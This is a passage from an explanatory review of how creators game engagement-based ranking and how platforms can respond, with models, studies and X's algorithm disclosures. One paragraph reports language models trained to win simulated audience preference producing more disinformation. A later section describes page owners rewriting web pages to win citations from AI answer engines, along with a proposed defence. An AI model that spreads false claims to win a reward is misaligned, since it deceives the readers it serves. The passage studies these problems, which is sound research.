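| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All six correlations are positive, and all but the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues also plotted the distribution of favourites at each level of anger, and angrier tweets generally had more favourites. They take this as support for the model but note that the correlations are weak, perhaps because participants used the anger scale differently.

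The main problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. If anger gets a tweet more favourites, the correlation will be positive even if no author puts effort into quality. The test therefore can't distinguish the model from a world in which creators only game the ranking. A better measure would reflect the work behind a tweet, such as whether the author checked the facts.

Other details also weaken the evidence for the model. Immorlica and colleagues report positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, which suggests that favourites go to emotional tweets in general. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation for all tweets is higher than for either political or non-political tweets alone, so part of it must reflect differences between the two genres. Since viewers surely differ in tolerance, the model doesn't firmly predict a positive correlation across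 all tweets, and a negative one would not have refuted it.

Later simulations measure quality or gaming more directly, though none tests the equilibrium. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) had one language model rank documents in six domains and a second rewrite some of the lower-ranked ones to resemble the winners. A third model, from a different developer, judged quality. Over 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, but stayed positive. Quality itself did not steadily decline. Rewriting documents toward randomly chosen features had a smaller effect in the three domains where the researchers tried it.

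That result fits the idea that adapting to a ranking makes the ranking less informative, but it probably understates gaming. The instructions required the rewriting model to preserve facts and invent nothing, which rules out some of the easiest ways to game the ranking. The simulated creators also respond only to the latest ranking and don't anticipate what rivals will do.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles, rewarding posts that a simulated audience preferred. They then checked the posts for false claims, which are a kind of gaming. After one form of training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won 52.4%, but their share of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.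 The simulated readers had to choose one of two posts, so they lacked the option to leave, which makes quality worthwhile for creators in the game of Immorlica and colleagues.

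## Making gaming costlier, and publishing or hiding the rule

Platforms often try to make gaming harder. They demote misleading thumbnails, and many keep their ranking rules secret so that creators have to guess what raises a score. In the competition for recommendations that Immorlica and colleagues model, making gaming harder can lower the quality of the videos people watch. If all viewers have the same tolerance, average quality falls steadily as γ, the relative effort of gaming, rises from 0 toward 1. Ranking by engagement therefore produces as much quality as ranking by quality only if gaming takes no effort.

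Immorlica and colleagues see this as a reason to publish ranking rules, because creators who know the rule spend less effort working out how to game it. But the theorems are about the effort creators put into quality, and enjoyment can move in the opposite direction.

### Why costlier gaming lowers quality

Suppose there are two creators, and t and u0 both equal 1 for the viewers. As before, these viewers accept one unit of gaming in a video with no quality and one more for each unit of quality, so creators do quality work only to get viewers to accept more gaming. If gaming takes more effort, that extra acceptance is worth less to creators.

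The prize is worth 1, so no creator puts more than 1 unit of effort into a video. The first unit of gaming takes γ units of effort, and each further unit takes 1 + γ because the creator must also add a unit of quality to keep the viewer. The most quality anyone produces is therefore (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 1 if gaming takes no effort and a third if γ is 0.5.

Creators again randomise so that every choice has an expected payoff of zero, so a video's chance of winning equals the effort it took. That effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages a half whatever γ is, but γ changes how creators divide it between quality and gaming. When gaming takes no effort, all their effort goes into quality, while at γ = 0.5 five sixths of it goes into gaming.

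To find what viewers get, let F be the chance that a creator's gaming is at most g. F equals γg up to the first unit of gaming and (1 + γ)g − 1 after that. The creator who games more wins, and the chance that both creators game at most g is F². A winning video with more than one unit of gaming has quality g − 1 and gives no enjoyment. One with less has no quality and gives enjoyment 1 − g. Averaging over all winning videos gives

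- quality watched = (1 − γ)²(2 + γ) / [3(1 + γ)]
- enjoyment = γ²/3

| γ | Quality watched | Gaming in it | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1.667 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.391 | 1.378 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 1.056 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 0.021 | 0.807 | 0.213 |
| Just below 1 | about 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Above 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 1.667 |

The last row falls outside the assumptions of Immorlica and colleagues, who require that gaming raise engagement with less effort than quality does. Above γ = 1, quality takes less effort, so nobody games and creators compete exactly as they would under quality ranking.

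Below that point, enjoyment rises while quality falls because creators more often stay below the viewer's limit. Viewers get careless videos with fairly honest titles instead of careful videos with misleading titles that cancel the benefit of the care. But enjoyment never exceeds 1/3, while random ranking would give these viewers an enjoyment of 1.

A platform that makes gaming somewhat harder therefore gains little. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts quality by nearly two thirds and increases enjoyment by 0.07. Raising it from 0.8 to just over 1 increases enjoyment by about 1.45. The platform can also make quality the easier way to raise a score by reducing how much gaming adds to the score. If γ is 0.5, this happens once a unit of gaming adds less than half as much as a unit of quality.

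A partial crackdown is even worse for content that is worthless without work, such as a news report. If u0 is 0, average quality is 2/[3(1 + γ)] while γ is below 1, so it falls from 0.667 when gaming is free (γ = 0) to 0.444 at γ = 0.5 and 0.333 just below 1. Viewers' enjoyment stays at zero over this range, so nothing offsets the lost quality. Once γ passes 1, quality and enjoyment both jump to 0.667.

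If viewers can't spot gaming before they watch and never hold it against a creator, creators do no quality work at any γ below 1. Making gaming harder then can't reduce quality work, and it helps viewers by reducing gaming.

### Whether publishing the rule helps

The argument for publishing the rule is that publishing lowers γ and that a lower γ raises quality. The second claim holds in the model, but it is a poor reason to publish if the platform cares about viewers' enjoyment. If publishing lowered γ from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example above, quality would nearly triple, but viewers would lose most of the little enjoyment they had.

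The first step is also doubtful, because γ in the model is the effort that each unit of gaming takes, while working out a secret rule is mostly a one-off task. A large channel can spread that work over hundreds of videos, so publishing the rule may hardly change γ for it. And with a mixed audience, quality can stay low even if gaming takes no effort.

Immorlica and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Ghalme and colleagues that favours openness for a different reason: a decision-maker who hides the rule can't fully anticipate how people will respond to it.

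Kleinberg and Raghavan object to secrecy on more practical grounds. People can learn much about a hidden rule by watching the decisions it produces, so it tends not to stay secret. Insiders also learn more about it than everyone else, which gives them an advantage. Both problems seem likely on a platform, where anyone can see which posts do well but only some creators can afford to run experiments or hire a consultant.

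### Keeping creators unsure

Jeremy Bentham made the case for secrecy in 1830, when he argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this idea and work out when it holds.

An agent divides effort between two tasks. Both are useful to the principal, who wants a reasonable balance of the two. One task takes more effort than the other, and only the agent knows which. The agent games the scheme by neglecting the harder task, so neither task is gaming effort in the sense used so far.

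Suppose the principal announces a fixed rate of pay for each task. An agent will do both only if the harder task pays more by exactly enough to offset its extra difficulty. But agents who find that task easy would like such a contract even more, and they would do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

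A principal can instead commit to tossing a coin after the work is done. One task then earns a rate b and the other a lower rate kb, and the agent doesn't know in advance which will be which. An agent who dislikes risk hedges by working on both. If the harder task takes λ times as much effort as the easier one, the gap between the two efforts is

ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rb(1 − k)]

where r measures dislike of risk. The formula applies as long as the agent does some of both, which requires k to be below 1/λ.

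Suppose the harder task takes 20% more effort, b is 1, and the task that loses the toss earns nothing (k = 0). An agent with r = 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With r = 1, the split is 0.31 to 0.12. If r is below about 0.4, the agent ignores the harder task and hopes the easier one wins the toss.

Opacity can beat every published linear scheme if the principal values balance highly enough, meaning that the two tasks are strong complements. Ederer and colleagues prove this for three limiting cases:

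- The agent finds one task only slightly harder than the other.
- The agent is very averse to risk, and the measures of performance contain little noise.
- The noise in the two measures is tiny, or almost identical for both.

In these cases the principal does nearly as well as if it knew which task the agent found harder. Numerical examples suggest that opacity is also better in a range of less extreme cases.

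Hiding the rule makes wages uncertain, so an employer has to pay workers more to accept the risk. A published contract can always get the same total effort with less risk. Publishing is the better choice if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk much, or if balance between the tasks matters less to the employer than their difference in difficulty matters to the worker.

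A platform that pays no wage can leave this risk with its creators. Those who need next month's views to pay the rent will probably hedge the most and suffer the most from the uncertainty. A media company with hundreds of channels is nearly indifferent to risk, so a secret rule will barely change how it divides its effort.

### Secrecy against tricks

Hedging can also reduce gaming effort itself. In the earlier example with two signals, an hour of research adds 2 to both clicks and watch time, while an hour of thumbnails adds 3 only to clicks and an hour of padding adds 3 only to watch time. Now suppose that some creators are gifted at thumbnails and get 5 clicks an hour from them, that others are gifted at padding and get 5 units of watch time an hour, and that the platform can't tell the two groups apart.

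No published pair of weights makes research the best choice for both kinds of creator. With equal weights, both spend the whole hour on their favourite trick, which scores 5 against 4 for research. Suppose the platform instead tosses a coin after creators have spent their hour, and counts either clicks or watch time alone. A creator who values a reward at its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk, then spends two thirds of the hour on research. A creator who doesn't mind risk still spends the whole hour on the trick, because it scores 2.5 on average against 2 for research.

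But a published rule can do better than the coin if it can be nonlinear. Scoring each video by the lower of its two signals, which also worked for Ana and Ben, makes a full hour of research the best choice for both kinds of creator without exposing anyone to risk.

Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, too, the principal could in theory replace any coin-toss scheme with a published nonlinear contract that is worth as much to the agent and costs less. They set such contracts aside as complicated to describe and hard for agents to understand. Taking the lower of two numbers is easy enough to explain, but a comparable rule for dozens of signals might not be. The case for secrecy is strongest where no simple published rule works.

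### Giving manipulable signals less weight

A platform can also discourage gaming by relying less on signals that creators can inflate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that the right weight on such a signal is lower than the data would suggest, even when the data already include gaming.

In their model, each creator has a natural level of the signal, η, which reflects how relevant or good the content is. Each also has some skill at gaming, s. When the platform gives the signal a weight w in its score, creators raise it to

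x = η + mws

where m is how easy the signal is to manipulate. The platform wants its score to match η. It can subtract the average amount of gaming, but it can't tell a good creator from a skilled gamer. If m is 1, and η and s are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from underusing the signal. The second comes from gaming, which grows with the weight and is then multiplied by the weight in the score.

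| Policy | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1 |
| Trust data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1 |
| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A platform that relies on its old data does no better than one that ignores the signal. If it keeps re-estimating the weight as creators respond, it ends up at 0.68, the weight that fits the data creators produce in response to it. A slightly lower weight would be better, because near 0.68 the platform loses almost nothing by fitting the data a little less well and gains noticeably from less gaming.

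Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult because less gaming makes the signal more reliable, so a fresh estimate would put the best weight at 0.74. An engineer who retrains the model on recent data and adopts the result will undo the policy. Publishing the weight might help the platform keep its commitment, because outsiders could see the weight rising again.

In the model, gaming makes the signal less informative only because creators differ in their skill at it. If everyone gamed equally, the platform could subtract the same amount from every score. In the example, doubling the spread of gaming skill raises the lowest possible error from 0.29 to 0.46, and halving the spread lowers it to 0.14. A secret rule that only some creators have worked out probably widens the spread, so it could make the ranking less accurate even if it reduced total gaming. That would add to Kleinberg and Raghavan's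 complaint about insiders.

Frankel and Kartik assume that all manipulation is gaming and that the platform cares only about accuracy. Subtracting average gaming from a video's score doesn't remove the gaming from the video, so viewers may still suffer from it. Putting less weight on a signal also weakens any reward it gives for quality effort. The advice to lower the weight therefore suits signals that creators move mainly by tricks much better than signals that respond strongly to good work.

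### What platforms disclose

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms have to name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. They don't have to publish numerical weights, so a creator may learn that replies matter but not how many likes a reply is worth.

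X has gone further. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it published a formula with weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that people could use this information to game the ranking, and noted that the company had soon changed the file. In January 2026, X released the code of a new system, and PPC Land reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed.

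That release left out the weights. According to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could see that a reply counted in a post's favour and a block against it, but not how strongly. Much of the selection had also moved into a trained model, which code alone doesn't explain. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann called the code less transparent than one might at first assume. He pointed out that earlier versions had directly revealed preferences for Musk's own posts.

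TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported in July that Musk had promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that it matches the running system. An August release added the model configuration, the filters and details of the core ranking system. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also describes a new feature that shows users whether any ranking system has affected their account or posts. Creators can use this to learn directly what others could only guess by experimenting.

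### How creators use the disclosures

People turned each release into advice within days. In January, PiunikaWeb (2026) told readers to leave hooks that make people want to reply, to ask questions without giving the answer, and to be slightly contrarian. Withholding an answer raises replies without making a post better, so it is gaming effort. The same article recommended building a clear niche, which may well help viewers find what they like.

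The advice became more exact once numbers were available. In August, the X user Malk told followers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a post's link was worth 40 likes, and that people who still optimised for likes were invisible. Houghton (2026) explained to musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* how X's treatment of native video, reply loops and links affected music promotion.

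This is weak evidence about what creators do. It shows that people quickly turn published rules into instructions, as one would expect if publication makes a rule easier to learn. It doesn't show how many creators followed the instructions, or whether their posts got better or worse. People also gave such advice when the rules were secret, though with less information.

Creators also track changes to the rule. Mick, who reads every release with help from the AI model Claude, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in December 2026 that the weight on a predicted "not interested" click had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. A like was worth 0.708. If a free report on each release reaches small creators as fast as large ones, insiders lose some of their advantage.

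Mick also described a countermeasure to the January advice. X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply and, according to its published description, gives them no points for predicted replies. If the labels are accurate, posts that people answer out of interest keep their points. Similar labels cover shares and clicks. X is thus publishing its rule while making one kind of gaming less rewarding, so a platform can do both.

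However, one switch is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty is active. Creators who dislike risk still have reason to use fewer reply hooks. Others may keep using them until they can tell from their own numbers whether the switch is on.

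## Choosing signals that track enjoyment

X is trying to keep replies a sign of real interest by labelling reply hooks. A platform can also rely more on signals that already track enjoyment closely. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study how to weight signals that differ in three ways. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a behaviour is when the viewer values the content more. Noise is the error in the platform's prediction of the behaviour, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours because the software has fewer examples to learn from. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to inflate the signal.

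### Weights that pick the better item

In the model, two creators each offer one item, and the viewer values one item more than the other on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours for each item and puts the item with the higher weighted sum of predictions first. Each prediction is the sum of the item's value, the viewer's bias toward that behaviour on that item, random noise and the creator's manipulation. The viewer's payoff is the chance that the better item comes first.

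Let VFⱼ be the value-faithfulness of behaviour j, measured as the expected gap between the two items, and σⱼ² the variance of the noise. The best weights for the viewer are proportional to

wⱼ = VFⱼ / σⱼ²

Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, while shares have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4. The ratios of value-faithfulness to variance are 1 and 0.5, so clicks get a weight of 2/3 and shares get 1/3. The better item then ranks first 84% of the time. This falls to 80% if the platform ignores noise and gives shares twice the weight of clicks because they are more faithful, and to 76% if it uses either signal alone.

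Shares get half the weight of clicks but affect the ranking just as much, because the gap in shares is twice as wide. With four times as many examples of sharing, the variance would typically fall to 1, the two weights would swap, and the better item would come first 94% of the time.

A platform can estimate value-faithfulness by asking some viewers whether they valued an item, then comparing how often they shared the items they valued with how often they shared the rest.

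### Why manipulation cancels out

Inflating behaviour j by eⱼ costs a creator aⱼeⱼ²/2, where aⱼ is the behaviour's strategy-robustness. In equilibrium, both creators choose

eⱼ = d × wⱼ / aⱼ

where d measures how likely it is that a slight change in score would swap the two items. Creators manipulate a behaviour more if it has a high weight, if it is easy to inflate, or if the contest is close. They manipulate little if noise decides the outcome anyway, or if the gap is so clear that a small push achieves nothing.

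Both creators face the same d and weights, and inflating a given signal takes them the same effort, so they add the same amount to their scores and the ranking doesn't change. In the example with clicks and shares, d is 0.18. If aⱼ is 1 for both signals, each creator adds 0.12 to clicks and 0.06 to shares, and the better item still comes first 84% of the time. If the signals were harder to inflate, the creators would spend somewhat less effort on manipulation, but the viewer would see the same ranking. The best weights for viewers therefore don't depend on strategy-robustness, though creators as a group would prefer more weight on signals that are hard to inflate.

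This depends on several assumptions. If the creator of the worse item is better at gaming, the two efforts no longer cancel, and gaming makes the ranking less accurate, as it does in Frankel and Kartik's model. The viewer's payoff also depends only on the order of the items, so a misleading thumbnail does no harm in itself.

The formula can also fail when predictions are precise and signals are easy to manipulate, because the proof shows only that creators can't gain from small changes in effort. For example, with a single signal, a gap of 1, a standard deviation of 0.25 for the noise in that gap, and aⱼ = 1, the formula implies that both creators barely manipulate. But the creator of the worse item could inflate the signal by 1.2 and come first 79% of the time. After subtracting 0.72 for the effort, that creator's payoff would be about 0.07 instead of nearly zero, so the formula does not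 describe an equilibrium in this case.

### When creators choose quality

Milli and colleagues note that their result for viewers would not hold if creators' effort improved the content. Extending the example shows why. Suppose creators can also do quality work q at a cost of q²/2, and each unit raises every signal by its value-faithfulness. The creator's best response is q = d × (w₁VF₁ + w₂VF₂), and manipulation is the same as before. For clicks, aⱼ = 1, and shares are either four times or a quarter as costly to inflate.

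| Weights on clicks and shares | Better item first | Quality effort | Gaming if shares are hard to inflate | Gaming if shares are easy to inflate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 84% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0 and 1 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Quality effort hardly changes, but gaming varies widely. If shares are hard to inflate, a platform that counts only shares cuts gaming by about four fifths compared with the most accurate weights, but it picks the better item less often. If shares are easy to inflate, the same rule produces the most gaming of all. Strategy-robustness now matters to viewers too if gaming does them any harm. (For creators with a fixed number of hours, the substitutability test would still decide whether any weights can make pure quality work the best response.)

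Strategy-robustness is also the hardest of the three properties to measure, because creators take time to adapt and learn tricks from one another. Milli and colleagues suggest relying on interviews with creators and on knowledge of the field.

### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested their weights on a dataset of about 70 million web links. It covers every link shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times between 2017 and 2022, with counts of views and of six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry). The test used only links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, which attracted 90% of all link views.

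The dataset doesn't record how much readers valued a link, so the researchers treated a love reaction as worth 1 and every other reaction as worth its correlation with love. They calculated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. They compared several weightings, including value-faithfulness divided by variance, value-faithfulness alone, and Facebook's own weights at the time, which counted every reaction other than a like as five likes.

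Dividing by variance put the most weight on loves and wows, while value-faithfulness alone favoured loves and likes. The weights that accounted for variance produced the most total value. They also put less of what Facebook's fact-checking partners judged to be misinformation among the top links, and favoured websites that experts rated more highly. Without noise, weighting by value-faithfulness alone would by definition have been the best choice, so its worse performance supports the claim that noise matters.

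However, some of that noise may not exist in Facebook's internal data, because the company added random errors to the published counts to protect privacy. These errors had a standard deviation of 22 for likes and 10 for each other reaction, which may partly explain why likes got less weight. The results on misinformation and website quality are more convincing than the result on value, because those judgements don't come from the reactions.

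The links were also fixed, so publishers could not respond. If Facebook adopted these weights, a publisher could collect loves and wows with heart-warming or amazing stories, which are often easier to invent than to find.

### Watch time and the impulsive viewer

Watch time is a signal with little noise because nearly every view generates it, but how well it reflects what viewers value depends on why they keep watching. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a viewer has a reflective self, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive self that reacts faster.

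Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, until that self has had enough. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability s, the content's span. The time spent on an item could have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

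A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − s) items on average and brings the viewer v − W per item. In the second, only impulse keeps the viewer there. It lasts p/(1 − p) items and costs W per item. Together they give

- items watched = 1/(1 − s) + p/(1 − p)
- enjoyment = (v − W)/(1 − s) − pW/(1 − p)

If enjoyment would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With W = 1, some possible cases are:

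| Content | v | s | p | Items watched | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More to enjoy | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Hard to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Very hard to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest visits is not the viewers' favorite, it is either more moreish than the favorite or has a longer span and a lower value. Creators can game watch time in the same two ways, by making a video hard to stop watching or by spreading a short lesson over a long series.

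Watch time is a good guide to enjoyment if no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value per item. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05, value per item, v, stays within 0.05 of 2, and viewers would watch five items of the content they enjoy most. Choosing content by watch time then reduces their enjoyment by at most about 0.6 units out of roughly 5. But even if existing content meets these conditions, creators have a reason to make content that violates them once a platform rewards watch time.

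A few surveys could show whether this has happened. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with the length of the visit if span exceeds moreishness, and eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span. A platform that finds its longest visits are the least satisfying should put less weight on watch time.

### Return visits

People's reflective preferences determine whether they come back, so return visits should be harder to win with moreish content. Milli and colleagues mention in their audit of Twitter a method by Agarwal and others that uses when people return to judge whether recommendations match those preferences.

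In the basic model, though, the decision to visit shows only whether expected enjoyment is above zero. Content with an enjoyment of 5 and content with an enjoyment of 1 bring the viewer back equally. If a platform can adjust only moreishness and maximises watch time, it raises moreishness until enjoyment is exactly zero, beyond which the viewer quits. Real viewers differ in what else they could do with their time, so they would probably drop out gradually as enjoyment falls, which would make return visits more informative.

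Return visits are also hard to attribute to one creator. People come back to a platform because of everything they saw there, so a single creator who pads videos bears little of the loss. If the platform counts returns to each channel instead, a creator can win them by ending on cliffhangers or cutting one video into five parts.

### What people say they want

Stated preferences avoid the problem of impulse because people have to stop and judge. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, engagement-ranked tweets were angrier than chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the author's political opponents by 0.24 each. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and wanted the engagement-ranked political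 tweets less (by 0.18).

The researchers then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore create an echo chamber.

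Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided both problems. The pool was also small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. On a real platform, creators could start writing such tweets if the ranking rewarded them.

Creators could also respond in a worse way, by writing more attacks on their readers' opponents. If readers say they want these attacks, writing them improves a creator's score on stated preferences. The attacks even count as quality work if enjoyment is defined as what readers endorse on reflection.

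Some everyday behaviours seem to match people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones X's algorithm promoted tended to express values the user cared less about (−0.15).

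| Behaviour | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

X has given predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes, although replies match people's values worst. One explanation Epstein and colleagues consider is that people often reply in order to object. A creator can exploit this by posting something that readers will want to correct.

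The evidence on replies is limited because they made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions in the analysis. Content can also match a person's values without being what they most enjoy. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may still prefer to watch football.

### Surveys after viewing

The review by Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. Platforms usually send these surveys to a random sample of viewers, whereas likes and comments come mostly from a small group of very active users. Random sampling makes it harder for a creator to rank highly by mobilising a few loyal fans.

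Surveying viewers protects less well against fake accounts. Real viewers on Kuaishou answer fewer than 2% of its surveys, so a fake account that answered every survey would give more than fifty times as many answers per view as a real person. If only 2% of a video's views were fake, about half of its survey answers could be fake.

The wording of the question affects what creators have to aim for. Workshop participants said it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. If a decent video and an excellent one get the same answer, creators gain nothing by improving the decent one. YouTube has tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which gives viewers more room to rate an excellent video above a decent one.

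Because users rarely answer survey questions, platforms mostly rank by predicted answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook factored predicted answers to its "worth your time" question into its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The test was too short to show much about how creators would adapt.

The typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers means that the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Creators therefore have many ways to raise the prediction without pleasing anyone, such as copying the format of videos that got good answers. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between kinds of content, such as cats and politics, so creators could look for topics where it overestimates the answers.

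### Quality ratings and user controls

Many participants had found that content with higher quality scores tended to get less engagement, especially if it was about politics or health. Giving weight to quality can still benefit a platform. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

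Creators can game a quality score by copying the features that raters or software score highly. Some scores use a page's history instead of its content. Facebook, for example, has compared the clicks a website gets on Facebook with the traffic it gets elsewhere. A site can't improve that comparison with a better headline, but it could do so by buying outside traffic.

Another approach is to reward content that appeals to different kinds of people. A Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. To game this signal, a creator has to please readers who usually disagree with each other, or control fake accounts that pass for both sides. Either is probably harder than stirring up one side. The signal does little to reward content with a narrow audience, even when the content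 is good.

Viewers can also hide a post or block an account, but on most platforms only a few percent of them use such controls. Even so, when Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict dislikes and included those predictions in its ranking, the measure of posts worth people's time rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

The main threat here is that people report or hide posts to hurt a competitor or a cause. Platforms respond by capping the effect of these signals, or by trusting some users' reports more than others'. This is another reason to be careful with very large penalties for complaints, because a large penalty makes a false complaint more powerful.

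### Checkable facts

All the signals so far come from viewers or raters. For informative content, a platform can instead reward facts that it can check. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) proposes this for AI answer engines, which answer questions and cite web pages as sources. Page owners rewrite their pages to attract citations. In a simulation with a standard warning against manipulation, five rounds of rewriting filled pages with unsupported claims.

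Under the proposal, the platform compares each page before and after a rewrite. A language model counts the facts, n, that the old version supports and the new version makes easier to find. The page earns a credit of

λ × min(cap, c × n)

where c is the credit per fact and λ sets the strength of the reward. The platform subtracts this credit from a suspicion score, which rises with the size of the edit and its resemblance to known manipulation. It then shows the engine the least suspicious pages first. If a page about earphones moves the battery life, the weight and the sweat resistance to a more prominent place, it earns credit for three facts. Adding "expert-recommended" without support earns nothing and can raise suspicion.

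Xu and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations with three sets of questions and three answer engines. Their main score adds together two measures of the rewritten pages' visibility, the share that the defence takes away and the change compared with before any rewriting. The scheme beat the best alternative by 12.1 percentage points on average.

That score is hard to interpret. Let V₀ be a page's visibility before rewriting, V₁ its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and V₂ its visibility with the defence. The score is then

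(V₁ − V₂)/V₁ + (V₂ − V₀)/V₀ = V₂ × (1/V₀ − 1/V₁)

For any rewrite that would raise visibility, the score is higher when the defence removes less of that gain. On shopping questions with Google's Gemini engine, the scheme scored 16.6 and a simple warning scored 0.7. The reported figures imply that, without a defence, the rewrites made under the scheme would have raised visibility by about 19%, and those made under the warning by about 1%. The difference in scores therefore comes mostly from page owners writing pages that the engine is more likely to cite, which helps users only if those pages are better.

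Direct measures suggest that the rewritten pages were only slightly better under the scheme than under the best alternative, which removed suspicious pages altogether. On shopping questions, a language model gave the pages an average score of 0.760 under the scheme and 0.741 under the alternative. The answers scored 0.520 and 0.515.

The researchers also tested several ways to game the scheme. When they told the simulated page owners the rule, the scheme's advantage shrank but did not disappear. When they removed the suspicion penalty and kept the reward, the main score turned negative because owners collected credit without restraint. They then let owners create outside pages to back up invented claims. Checking against those pages let many of the false claims through, so the scheme checks only against the page's earlier version.

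That choice limits what the scheme can reward. An owner who spends an hour finding new facts earns no credit for them, because the old version doesn't contain them, and a new page has no old version. An owner could also put a false claim in the first version and earn credit later by moving it to the top. To reward research, the platform would need an outside source that page owners can't control, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

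## Ranking systems that learn from viewer feedback

Most of the ranking rules in the models so far stay fixed while creators respond. A real recommender system keeps updating its estimates from new clicks, minutes watched and survey answers, so a video posted today affects how often the platform recommends its creator tomorrow. Because the reward comes after the work, the creator's incentive depends on how quickly the system updates.

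An online learning algorithm makes a decision, observes the result, and uses it to adjust the next decision. It is a bandit algorithm if it observes only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler who plays one machine doesn't find out what the others would have paid, and a platform similarly sees how viewers react only to the videos it shows them. Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, which is how much the platform loses compared with a benchmark such as always making the best choice.

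### Why slow learning discourages effort

Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study a model in which creators make new content in every round and can't game the system. The platform recommends one creator to each arriving viewer based on past content, before it knows anything about the new content. A recommendation is worth 1 to the creator, or δ if it comes one round later. Making content of quality q reduces the creator's payoff by qᶜ, whether or not the platform recommends the creator.

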